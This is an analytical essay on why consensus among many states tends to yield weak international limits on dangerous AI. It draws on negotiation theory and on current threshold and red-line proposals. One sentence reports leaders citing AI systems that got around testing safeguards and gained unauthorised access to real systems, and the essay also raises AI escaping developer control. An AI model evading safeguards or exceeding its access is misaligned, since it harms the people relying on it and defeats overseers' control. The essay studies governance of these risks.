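# Lowest-common-denominator outcomes in large negotiations and international limits on dangerous AI

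## What would states be negotiating, and what counts as a tighter limit?

International limits on dangerous AI are rules, agreed by several states, that restrict the most capable AI systems, meaning those that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or that could escape their developers' control. No global limit of this kind exists. On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) describes the framework he wants as "globally inclusive".

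When many states must all agree, the text often ends up as a lowest-common-denominator outcome, an agreement no more demanding than its least willing party accepts. Including more states might instead make an AI agreement stricter, because only a few developer states, above all the United States and China, host the companies that build the most capable systems. Nearly all others are non-developer states, which host no such company and may want stricter rules. Judging whether broader participation would weaken or strengthen an agreement requires knowing what the states would be agreeing to and what "stricter" means.

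### Thresholds and red lines

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which a developer or a state must take a stated action, such as adding safeguards or stopping. OpenAI has one for hacking. A model reaches its "Critical" level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an autonomous agent, including during training. OpenAI took these steps before it had proof that Astra had crossed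 the threshold, while a threshold that required proof would have let the work continue.

A red line is a capability, behaviour or use of AI that an agreement forbids outright. A simple example is a ban on letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents accepted that principle in 2024.

The campaign most closely tied to the term is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations. By mid-2026 the organisers counted over 300 individuals and over 90 organisations. The organisers ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms",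 by the end of 2026.

Their roadmap, on the Global Call for AI Red Lines website, is more modest. They hope that the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum, will help define the lines, and that by the end of 2026 either a General Assembly resolution will invite negotiations or a group of willing states will launch them. The deadline would then mark the start of treaty talks. Even that start looks likely to be late. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still asking for agreed red lines, and the year that Guterres has proposed runs to late 2027.

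The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the wording to scientists and diplomats. Its examples fall into two groups, which *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, also separates. Some lines forbid uses, such as mass surveillance in public spaces, and bind whoever deploys the system. Others forbid behaviours, such as helping anyone with a biological weapon, and bind whoever designs the system. The type of line affects which states would support it. Limits on behaviour fall mostly on companies in a handful of states, so other states can support them with little burden to themselves. A ban on surveillance would restrict every government with a police force, so a state that wants strict limits on behaviour may accept quite lax ones on surveillance.

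Thresholds and red lines also overlap, because a threshold that requires stopping permanently is in effect a red line.

### Who draws the lines now

AI companies mostly set the limits themselves, and they can change them. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, clarified its threshold for AI-driven research in April and revised the one for new chemical and biological weapons in May. Legislators have begun to add legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The EU act also bans some uses of AI outright, including social scoring.

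No global body sets thresholds or red lines. In a ministerial statement after the 2024 Seoul AI summit, 27 countries and the EU accepted a role in "identifying thresholds" at which risks would be severe without mitigation (quoted in Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds*). Twenty-two leaders signed the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) in September 2026. In it, they ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Neither the United States nor China signed. The statement specifies no thresholds and has no binding force, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

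Negotiators would therefore probably start from company drafts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already includes a table of recommendations for the whole industry, which lists the capability thresholds that would call for stronger precautions.

### Four parts of depth

Political scientists distinguish the breadth of an agreement, meaning how many states take part, from its depth, meaning how much it changes their behavior from what it would have been without the agreement. Nobody can determine depth from the text alone, because nobody can observe what states would have done otherwise. A treaty against AI control of nuclear launch might have very little depth for the United States and China, even with an absolute prohibition, if both would have kept humans in charge anyway. Readers can, however, find four things in the text that help determine depth.

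One subject of negotiation is where to draw the line, which includes both the level of capability and the precision of the definition. A vague line lets each government decide that its own companies have not crossed it. The OECD essay contrasts a ban on "power-seeking" by AI systems, which might or might not cover a persuasive answer to a question, with a ban on self-replication, which involves identifiable acts. Even a precise line would be politically contested. In December 2025 The Future Society, one of the organisations behind the Global Call, gathered 76 experts in London. Its report, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, records their worry that because AI systems already help to improve other AI systems, and do so gradually, any cut-off would look arbitrary and states would fight over it.

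States would also have to negotiate what must happen once a system crosses the line. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the duties depend on the level. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the "High" level before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An international text could require much less. The leaders' call of September 2026 calls for a body that can convene states but does not specify what they would have to do when they meet.

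Legal force gets the most attention, perhaps too much. At a 2026 summit in Spain on military AI, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a pledge of 20 principles, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. About 60 had endorsed an earlier, vaguer text. Neither text was binding. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. This is a small example of a more concrete text attracting fewer signatories, though not a clear-cut one, because delegates also blamed the hesitation on tension between the United States and its European allies.

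Finally, how tight a limit is depends on whether anyone checks compliance. Many of the experts in London feared that red lines without technical verification would be purely symbolic. The OECD essay goes further and would require developers to show in advance that a system will stay within the line, though it concedes that they probably cannot do so for many current language models. If a treaty applied that requirement literally, most of the restriction would come from the requirement itself, and a line that looked moderate could keep whole classes of systems off the market.

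A single text can become tighter on one of these parts and looser on another. Anthropic's policy is not a treaty, but it shows how this happens. In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced a new version that kept the company's commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The rewrite of February 2026 introduced Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models Anthropic has deployed. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in overseeing the company, authority to request outside review of those reports. This added more checking, but the same month Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require a pause, which makes stopping optional where the earlier text had required it. People who believed the earlier promise to stop will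 see a retreat, while people who never believed it will give more weight to the outside review. A claim that an international text has become weaker or stronger is similarly unclear unless it names the part that changed.

### Which way is up

A limit is tighter if it extends to less capable systems, requires more of the systems it covers, or is more binding. Lowering a capability threshold therefore tightens a limit, even though lowering a standard means relaxing it.

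Raising a training-compute threshold loosens the limit, though it is easy to mistake for tightening. *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and says governments should raise it once they judge models above it to be safe. That may be sensible, but it would exempt models that the old threshold caught.

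A fixed compute threshold can also become looser or tighter over time. If developers learn to get the same capability from fewer operations, dangerous models will start to fall below the threshold, a concern that participants raised at the London meeting. The threshold will also cover more models each year if developers train with more computing power.

A strictness scale from 0 (no limit) to 100 (the tightest limit anyone proposes) avoids the confusion, because a higher number always means a tighter limit. The scale reduces four parts to one number and is useful only for following an argument.

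### Who can say no

Under unanimity, every state must vote in favour. Consensus requires only that no state formally object, so a government that dislikes a text can let it pass by keeping quiet. In many bodies this still gives each state a veto, because one objection is enough to block the text, though chairs have sometimes declared consensus over a delegation's protest. Under majority voting, a text passes with more than half of the votes, or two-thirds where the rules require it. Outvoted states cannot block adoption, but if the text is a treaty, they can normally refuse to join it.

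What a state will accept depends on the reversion point, which is what happens if states reach no agreement. For AI this is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies write and revise their own thresholds under a few laws. A developer state may be comfortable with that because its own companies set the thresholds. A non-developer state has little influence over those companies but would still be affected if something went wrong. The reversion point can also get worse for everyone. The leaders who signed the September call cited recent cases of AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. If a government comes to fear what would happen without an agreement, it has reason to accept a tighter one.

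The case for expecting weak limits is nearly arithmetic. Suppose that three developer states would accept a strictness of at most 30, 45 and 60. If each has a veto, they can agree on 30 at most. Now add a hundred states, each with a veto. If all of them would accept more than 30, the ceiling stays at 30, but if one would accept only 20, it falls to 20. No newcomer can raise the ceiling unless a state changes its position. This is procedural loosening, the weakening of a limit because more parties hold a veto, and the reasoning is known as Underdal's law, after the political scientist Arild Underdal. Some of the experts in London similarly expected non-democratic states to stall UN talks on autonomous weapons or dilute the standards. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that those talks ended in November 2026 with a softened agreement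 to continue for two more years, although campaigners noted that most countries supported work towards a treaty.

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines use the same phrase to promote their proposal. They write that red lines are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", because even rivals want to avoid a disaster that would cross their borders. They have a point, since the least willing state sets the lowest common denominator, and if that state is frightened enough, the limit could be fairly strict.

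Adding states may instead tighten a limit. Non-developer states earn little from frontier AI and gain no military lead from it, yet an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond control would reach them too. They should therefore want tighter limits than the developers do, and they are far more numerous. Suppose 30, 45 and 60 are now the levels of strictness that the three developers prefer, so the median preference is 45. If ten states that prefer 80 join them, the median rises to 80. This is preference-driven tightening, in which a limit becomes stricter because the added parties want stricter rules. A majority could adopt 80 immediately. But unless the vote made refusing more politically damaging, the developers could stay out, leaving a strict treaty that covers none of the systems it was written for.

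The newcomers may not want 80, either. In Barbados, participants urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but Mia Mottley, the host prime minister, also said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, Xinhua reported. A government that wants both might trade some strictness for access to computing power. When more states join the talks, under what decision rules does the added demand for strict limits outweigh the added vetoes?

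## Why would consensus among many states produce weak limits?

Consensus among many states usually produces weak limits because each state can veto stronger ones. The standard explanation is the law of the least ambitious program, which Underdal (1980) formulated in *The politics of international fisheries management*, a study of fishing in the Northeast Atlantic. The law applies when states can manage a problem only by agreement among all the significant parties, and when they judge the proposed rules purely on their merits. Collective action will then stop at "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" (Underdal, quoted in Hovi and Sprinz 2006, *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*).

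### What the law assumes

Underdal started from three premises. First, states decide by unanimity or consensus, because most international decisions are agreements that need the consent of every state they apply to. Second, each government works out how a proposal would probably affect it and takes its position accordingly. Third, each state cares only about its own results, not about what other countries gain. The need for consent gives every state a veto, and the other two premises explain why a reluctant government would use it. Such a government expects a stricter rule to leave it worse off, and it will not accept that loss to benefit others.

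For an AI treaty, the premise about consent is fairly safe, since a treaty normally cannot bind a state that has refused it. The premise about self-regard is much more doubtful. The United States and China compete over AI, and a government in a race cares what its rival gains. It might refuse a limit that would benefit it because the limit would benefit the rival more. It might also accept a far stricter limit than it otherwise would, provided the rival accepts the same one. What a developer state will sign then depends on who else signs, and bringing in a rival could make the limit stricter. Hovi and Sprinz note that Underdal offered the premises as useful assumptions, not as facts about states.

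In 1998 he also narrowed the law to pivotal parties. In practice, a state has a veto only if the agreement cannot do without it, because otherwise the others can go ahead. Even a superpower may be dispensable. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force even though the United States had repudiated it. For limits on frontier AI, the two main developer states are pivotal on almost any view. Most other states are not, unless they negotiate in a forum whose rules let any member block the text.

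### Rules that get stuck

In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) gave a related account with a different prediction. He wanted to explain why the European Community of the 1980s neither advanced nor fell apart, and found the same pattern in West Germany, where the federal government shared many decisions with the Länder, or regional governments. The trap requires that central decisions depend directly on the agreement of the member governments, and that this agreement be unanimous or nearly so. Once such a system has adopted a policy, any government that still benefits from it can block a change.

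Scharpf's main example was the Common Agricultural Policy, which kept food prices far above world levels. Farmers produced huge surpluses, and Europeans paid for them through higher shop prices and through the subsidies the Community needed to buy, store and dispose of the food. West Germany was a large net contributor to the budget and had strong financial reasons to want reform, but it had insisted on the high prices to protect its farmers. By the time governments saw how the costs would grow, the unanimity requirement kept them from changing the policy.

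Underdal's law therefore predicts weak rules, while Scharpf's trap predicts that existing rules will persist, whether strict or lax. Scharpf argued that governments can escape the trap if they treat the matter as a shared problem to solve instead of bargaining over their separate shares. He also suspected that unanimity might not take hold at all among a very large number of governments, because getting everyone to agree would take too much effort. If so, adding enough states to negotiations over AI could break the consensus rule itself. UN practice gives this idea only mixed support. The General Assembly can vote, but many bodies with nearly universal membership still work by consensus.

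### The arithmetic of a minimum

In the simplest model of lowest-common-denominator outcomes, each state has a preferred level of strictness and vetoes anything stricter. The agreed limit is then the one the least strict state prefers, so adding a state can weaken the limit but never strengthen it.

How far the limit falls depends on where the preferences lie. Suppose each state's preference is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The chance that one state prefers more than some level t is 1 − t/100, so the chance that all n states do is (1 − t/100)^n. Integrating that expression from 0 to 100 gives the expected minimum, 100/(n + 1). More simply, n random points divide the scale into n + 1 gaps that are equally long on average, and the minimum is at the end of the first gap.

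| Number of states | Expected minimum | Expected median | Expected minimum if no state prefers less than 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 50 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 28 | 3.4 | 50 | 42.1 |
| 193 | 0.5 | 50 | 40.3 |

With 28 participants, the number that accepted the Seoul ministerial statement, the expected limit is close to zero. With all 193 UN members, it is half a point. The median stays near 50 and varies less as the group grows, so the average state is no less willing in a larger group.

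The first few additional states weaken the limit most. Going from two states to five weakens it by almost 17 points on average, while going from 28 to 193 weakens it by about three. The chance that one more state weakens the limit also shrinks, from one in six for the sixth state to one in 193 for the last. On this model, a summit of 28 states is nearly as worrying as universal membership.

These figures are not forecasts, and they depend most on the assumption that preferences run all the way down to zero. The last column of the table drops that assumption. If no government wants a strictness below 40, 193 states with vetoes still end up just above 40. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines are in effect assuming something like this. The model also treats governments' preferences as independent, which is questionable because governments often negotiate in blocs. If the 193 states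 formed five blocs whose members agreed, the expected minimum would be the figure for five states, 16.7. Finally, the model holds every state to the same limit, an assumption that the political scientist Michael Gilligan later dropped.

### Twelve states

Random draws mix up how many states join with what those states want, but a fixed example separates the two. In this example, developer state A prefers a strictness of 20 and developer state B prefers 40. Ten non-developer states prefer 10, 30, 50, 50, 60, 60, 70, 70, 80 and 90.

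A and B on their own agree on a limit of 20. If every non-developer except the one that prefers 10 then joins, the group grows from two to eleven and every member has a veto, but the limit stays at 20 because A is still the least willing. When the last state joins, the limit drops to 10, as it would have if that state had been the only one to join A and B.

Both sides of the argument about participation can cite these same twelve states in their favour. The non-developers generally want much stricter limits than the developers do, and adding them raises the median preference from 30 to 55. Under consensus, their enthusiasm has no effect on the limit, but the one reluctant newcomer has a large effect. The position of the least willing participant is therefore a better guide to the result of a consensus negotiation than the number of participants or what most of them want.

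Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, made a similar point about national governments. He calls anyone who must agree to a policy change a veto player. If a new veto player's position lies between those of existing ones, the others "absorb" it, and the set of possible changes stays the same. For example, a French president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority adds little constraint on policy. But when the Socialist president François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws.

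Strictly, A and B absorb only the state that prefers 30, because the eight that prefer 50 or more lie outside the range between them. The eight states' vetoes are useless in the example because no limit exists yet, and a state that wants a strict rule gains nothing by blocking a mild one. If a strict limit already existed, they could use their vetoes to defend it.

### Where the law breaks down

Hovi and Sprinz accept that the law describes many real negotiations, but give four reasons why it applies less widely than people assume. Many bodies can decide by majority. Failure to agree may leave an existing rule in force instead of leaving each state to act on its own. Unanimity can block attempts to weaken cooperation as well as to strengthen it. And the order in which members vote on proposals can change the result.

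Their examples of majority voting include the UN General Assembly and most decisions of the Council of the European Union. The International Whaling Commission needs three-quarters of the votes to amend its schedule of regulations. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer allows a three-quarters vote on amendments if efforts to reach consensus fail. Still, the data they cite support Underdal's view more than these examples suggest. In a database of international environmental regimes, unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of the rules that states used in practice. Qualified majorities, which require more than half of the votes, made up 22% of the formal rules but only 8% of those used. States often have the power to outvote a reluctant state but do not use it, so a voting clause in an AI treaty would not prove that anyone intended to vote.

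Consensus can also require less than unanimity. König and Slapin (2006), in *From Unanimity to Consensus*, studied the convention that drafted a constitution for the EU in the early 2000s. Its chairman, the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that it would work by consensus and refused to hold formal votes. To understand what this meant in practice, König and Slapin compared it with a model of fifteen delegates spaced evenly along a line, one of whom prefers the status quo. Under unanimity nothing changes, because that delegate vetoes every proposal. Under simple majority the result is the median delegate's position. If thirteen of the fifteen must agree, the result is roughly midway between the status quo and the median delegate's position.

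They then surveyed 90 participants on 26 possible reforms. Delegates did better if their positions were close to the status quo, and also if they were close to the median. A rule somewhere between majority and unanimity should produce this pattern. The convention adopted changes on 15 of the 26 issues. An earlier conference at Amsterdam, where every government had a veto, had dropped the most contentious institutional reforms.

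The convention is good evidence that a determined chair can get past a few objectors. But every member state still had to ratify the constitution, and French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005. König and Slapin think the more permissive rule may have contributed to the rejection. An AI treaty would face the same risk, since a developer state that the chair ignored during negotiations could decline to ratify.

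Under consensus, the order of votes can change how strict a limit is. In a simple case, there are two states and no existing limit. The stricter state prefers 40, the laxer one prefers 25, and each would accept the other's proposal rather than have no limit. If they vote on 40 first, the laxer state vetoes it, knowing that the stricter one will then accept 25. If they vote on 25 first, the stricter state can safely veto it, because the laxer one will then accept 40. I would not rely much on this for treaty talks, where no fixed agenda stops the laxer state from proposing 25 again after it fails.

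The law assumes that states judge a rule on its own merits, so it doesn't account for side payments. In the 1980s the EU negotiated a directive on pollution from large combustion plants under unanimity, and the United Kingdom was the least willing member. Other governments compensated the UK's allies until it stood alone, and it then made concessions even though it could have vetoed the text. Buying consent can be expensive. Scharpf describes how the West German federal government often won the Länder's agreement by permanently improving their finances, and the federal share of total revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983.

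### What happens if nobody agrees

The minimum model assumes that each state holds out for exactly the limit it prefers. But a government that fears what will happen without a deal will accept a stricter limit than that. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews a model, developed mainly for American presidents and Congress, that shows how much stricter. One side makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or gets the reversion point, which is the outcome if there is no deal. If the state with the veto prefers p, the reversion point is q, and the state equally dislikes outcomes the same distance above and below p, it will accept anything between q and 2p − q.

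Suppose that strictness would be 0 without an agreement. For the state that prefers 10, that outcome is 10 points too lax. A limit of 20 is 10 points too strict, so if the state minds both errors equally, it will accept any limit up to 20. If it minds excessive strictness twice as much as excessive laxity, it will accept at most 15. If it minds laxity twice as much, perhaps because of a frightening accident, it will accept up to 30.

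In the twelve-state example, this raises the possible limits, but the reluctant newcomer still lowers what the group can agree on. A and B alone could now settle anywhere between 20 and 40, depending on who makes the offer, while all twelve could settle between 10 and 20. The most the strict states can get from the full group is therefore 20, the same as the lowest limit the two developers could agree on alone.

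Existing safeguards can make a reluctant state less willing to accept a strict limit. If A prefers 20 and believes that its companies' own policies already amount to 15, it will accept at most 25. If it thinks they amount to only 5, it will accept up to 35. Evidence that voluntary safeguards do not work could therefore do more for a treaty than further voluntary promises, at least with a government that wants some limit. A state that prefers no limit gains nothing from an agreement, and it will not fear a reversion point of 0 because that is the outcome it prefers.

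Cameron and McCarty also show why the number of vetoes is a poor measure of veto power. If everyone knows what the reluctant party will accept, the other side drafts its offer accordingly and no veto happens. In their model, vetoes occur when the side making the offer is unsure of the other's position. A summit text that passes without objection may therefore have lost its strictest provisions before the meeting began.

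### When a strict rule already exists

Once a limit is in force and can be changed only by unanimous agreement, the same vetoes can also keep it from being weakened. Suppose the twelve states already have a limit of 50. The four that prefer less will block any tightening, and the eight that prefer 50 or more will block any loosening. No existing limit between 10 and 90 can be changed, because every move makes at least one state worse off. If A and B were the only members, that range would run only from 20 to 40, and they could agree to loosen a limit of 60 that the twelve states would have kept in place.

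Hovi and Sprinz give several real cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed economic sanctions. Once the Council had imposed them, any permanent member could veto lifting them, so the power to block passed from the sceptics to the supporters. The convention on trade in endangered species requires two-thirds of the votes both to add a species to the list that bans trade and to remove it, so just over a third can keep a ban in place.

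Unanimity rules have also stopped governments from weakening a strong court. In the late 1980s the European Court of Justice made it easier for individuals to enforce their rights under Community law in national courts. At a conference in 1996 and 1997 the UK, which had the least ambitious program, led an attempt to curb the court's powers, including a proposal to limit governments' liability to grave and manifest breaches of the law. The attempt failed because the changes needed unanimous support.

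The limit therefore depends on the order in which states join. If all twelve negotiate together with no existing agreement, the minimum model gives a limit of 10. If A and B first agree on 20 and the others join later, the state that prefers 10 cannot lower the limit, because the rest will refuse.

This protection depends on how much a state would lose by leaving. In Scharpf's trap, members cannot realistically leave, but Hovi and Sprinz observe that a state may lose less by quitting an environmental treaty than by quitting the EU. If A could leave and go back to a strictness of 0, it would tolerate a limit of up to 40, by the same calculation as before. A would therefore leave if the limit were frozen at 60, and the limit would no longer cover its companies.

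### Revising a threshold

Capability thresholds need revision more often than most treaty rules do. A company such as Anthropic can revise its own thresholds without asking any government, but changing a treaty under consensus requires every member to agree. Scharpf argues that existing policies fit their purpose less and less as circumstances change, while one satisfied member is enough to keep them in place.

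Suppose that A and B set a compute threshold equivalent to a strictness of 20 and the other ten states then join. As developers learn to get the same capability from less computing power, the threshold's real strictness slips to 12. Most members want to restore it, but the state that prefers 10 likes 12 better than 20, so it vetoes the change. It will agree to tighten the threshold only once the strictness has fallen below 10. Even if the strictness has fallen to 5, that state will accept at most 15, still short of the original 20.

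The limit can also drift stricter without a vote. If developers use more computing power instead, its strictness might rise from 20 to 35. A would want to loosen it, but B and the eight strictest states would refuse. The threshold would by then cover models that nobody had judged dangerous, and A would have a growing reason to leave, though people who want tight limits might welcome the change.

Changing the default outcome changes which states need the others' consent. In 1984, the Community made some reforms to the farm policy that Scharpf studied, when it was running out of money and could raise more only by unanimous agreement. The UK and West Germany, which paid more into the budget than they got out, could finally use their vetoes to demand savings, and the Community adopted milk quotas. An AI treaty could create similar pressure with a clause that lowers the compute threshold every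 year unless members agree otherwise. States that wanted a looser limit would then have to persuade all the others. But reluctant states could foresee this and veto the clause when the treaty was drafted.

A frozen threshold does less harm if members may go further on their own. Scharpf warned that joint systems can fail to agree on a common solution and also take away their members' power to act separately. He complained that European rules had mainly frustrated more aggressive national efforts on pollution and consumer protection. A treaty that set a minimum and let any state impose stricter rules at home would preserve members' power to act separately. This would help developer states most, because they can stop a company on their territory from training a model, while a non-developer state can do little more than keep the finished product out of its own market.

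## Does the trade-off between breadth and depth hold up?

If the least willing member decides how strict a treaty is, the founders may do better to leave that state out at first. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) call this strategy sequential construction. A small group of committed states writes a demanding treaty, and others join later. The three political scientists had noticed that many international organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually want. They argued that a treaty that grows this way can become deeper than one that starts with everybody, and tested the claim on the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

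Downs, Rocke and Barsoom became interested in depth through an earlier dispute about compliance. Other scholars had found that states mostly obey treaties, even without much enforcement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs and his colleagues accepted this finding but not the optimistic conclusion, since a state can easily obey a treaty that requires little more than it would have done anyway. One of their examples was the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement to clean up the Mediterranean Sea. Its members reached consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased, according to a passage quoted in Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues' *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013).

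### Starting small

Gilligan, who criticizes the reasoning behind the trade-off, illustrates it with a simple example in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). Eleven states are numbered in order of preference, from state 1, which wants the strictest limit, to state 11, which wants the laxest. Members choose a single limit for all of them by majority vote, so they adopt the one the median member prefers. That is state 6's preferred limit if all eleven join, but state 3's stricter one if only the five strictest join.

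The founders' limit can survive after laxer members join if changing it takes more than a simple majority. Downs and colleagues assumed a two-thirds majority. Suppose the five founders have adopted state 3's limit and then admit states 6, 7 and 8. Five of the eight members now want a looser limit, but they need six votes. Admitting state 9 would give them the sixth. But even with all eleven states in the treaty, loosening the limit takes eight votes, including state 4's. If the states are evenly spaced, state 4 will not vote for anything looser than state 5's limit. Had all eleven founded the treaty together, they would have started at state 6's limit, and the five states that wanted a stricter one would not have had the votes to change it.

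Gilligan points out that although a small group of states cooperates more, the states outside it do not cooperate at all, so a deeper treaty may still achieve less than a broader one. This matters a great deal for AI, because a treaty would need the United States and China from the start, even if they were the least willing to join.

### Gilligan's objection

Gilligan noticed that treaty founders were often not choosy about members, though they should have been if more breadth meant less depth. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60% of the world's market economies, and the International Monetary Fund opened with 39, about 89%. India, one of the most protectionist countries, joined GATT almost immediately. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals came into force with members that accounted for 82% of world consumption. Gilligan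 found no sign that the founders had worried about a reluctant member holding back the rest.

He attributes the trade-off to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. For example, two of the three states around a polluted sea might be keen to clean it up, while the third has little interest. A single limit for all three would have to be lax enough for the third state to accept. If limits can differ, the two keen states have no reason to relax theirs, because the third state wants to pollute more itself but gains nothing if its neighbours do. A treaty under which the keen states cut a lot and the third cuts a little would leave all three better off.

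Gilligan then built a model to check that this still holds when states bargain. Each state prefers a certain level of pollution for itself and wants the others to emit nothing. Its loss is the squared gap between its actual and preferred pollution, plus the squares of every other state's pollution. One state proposes a list of members and a pollution level for each. If any invited state refuses, the round ends without a treaty and a randomly chosen state proposes next. Once a treaty is in place, members punish cheating by temporarily returning to their old pollution levels. The proposer therefore offers each state the least that will make it sign and comply, and keeps the rest of the gain for itself.

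In his main example, states 1 to 4 would each choose to emit 1 unit, and state 5 would choose 2. State 1 makes the proposal.

| Pollution | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0.465 | 0.514 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.333 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.465 | 2.182 |

Bringing in state 5, the reluctant state, makes states 2, 3 and 4 cut much more. State 5 reduces its pollution by a third, which benefits the other members, so they now gain more from the treaty than the minimum they needed to sign it. State 1 can therefore ask them for deeper cuts. Each of those cuts also benefits the remaining members, so state 1 can ask for slightly more still. State 1 takes part of the gain for itself by polluting slightly more than it would under the smaller treaty.

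State 5, however, would rather stay out, because its loss is 0.549 if the others make a treaty without it and 0.739 if it joins. It signs only because the model requires every invited state to agree. If it refuses, there is no treaty to free-ride on, and another round of unrestricted pollution follows. Gilligan admits this is a limitation, because real treaties usually come into force without every invited state. He shows that a reluctant member need not weaken the rules for the others, but he doesn't show that such a state would choose to join.

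If all states must share a common level, the trade-off returns once state 5 is reluctant enough. If Gilligan's payoffs stay the same except that state 5 prefers to emit 2.2, it would prefer any common level between 0.28 and 0.6 to no treaty. The other four would choose 0.25 on their own, so including state 5 makes the treaty slightly shallower. If state 5 prefers 2.3, it will refuse every common level, and the others must either go ahead without it or give it its own limit.

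Even where the trade-off exists, the broader treaty can leave the sea less polluted. If state 5 prefers to emit 2.2, a treaty under which all five states emit 0.28 each results in 1.4 units of pollution. A treaty under which only the other four states limit themselves, to 0.25 each, results in 3.2, because state 5 still emits 2.2. Excluding a state to keep the treaty deeper makes sense only if that state's own behaviour matters less than its effect on the treaty's terms.

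Gilligan gives the European Union as an example of a body that often does need one policy for all its members. When its predecessor adopted a common external tariff, some members had to raise their duties on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated. A shared currency means a single money supply, and before adopting a shared currency, governments argued about letting a "hard core" go ahead of the rest. As the EU has grown, it has sometimes let members recognise one another's standards instead of writing a common one, which Gilligan suggests may have been a way to avoid the trade-off.

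### One line or many?

A capability threshold looks like a single policy for all states, but its burden would fall almost entirely on those that develop frontier AI. A state with no frontier company is like a country in Gilligan's model that emits almost nothing, and it has no obvious reason to demand a looser limit. A hundred such states could join without weakening the limit, unless some of them hope to build frontier systems later or expect to lose access to systems built elsewhere.

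By the same reasoning, states that train no frontier models would not tighten the agreement much either. In Gilligan's example, the cuts got deeper because state 5 joined with a large cut of its own to exchange, and these states have no comparable cut to offer. Such a state might have more influence if it wrote the draft. When all five states in the model are identical, the proposer cuts its pollution only to 0.486 while the others have to cut theirs to 0.25, so the proposer has a large advantage. If a non-developer state proposed the text, no developer would have that advantage.

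Gilligan's keen and reluctant polluters accept different limits, but it seems much harder for the developer states to do the same. Pollution adds up, so a partial cut by a reluctant state is still useful. An AI system that escaped control could do its damage regardless of where it was trained, so a lax limit in one country might undo most of the benefit of strict limits elsewhere. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a stricter limit than its rival, either. Both are reasons for negotiators to set a single limit, at least for those two countries, and the trade-off is real when there is a single limit.

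Other parts of an agreement can vary more easily between members. A treaty could apply the same red line to all members but require inspections only in countries with very large data centres, and give poorer states longer to pass the necessary laws. Most members could then accept strict inspection rules because they would have little for inspectors to examine.

### Does a growing treaty get shallower?

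Trade is one of the few areas where depth can be measured, because economists can estimate how much two countries would have traded without an agreement. In the draft paper *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) did this for the GATT and its 1995 successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). They chose these two bodies because both work by consensus.

The study uses a gravity model, a standard statistical model of trade between pairs of countries. The main version controls for each pair's usual level of trade and for years in which a country imported or exported unusually much or little. It estimates how much more two countries traded when both were members, and whether that increase shrank as membership grew. The data contain 681,086 observations, each recording one country's imports from another in one year between 1948 and 2012.

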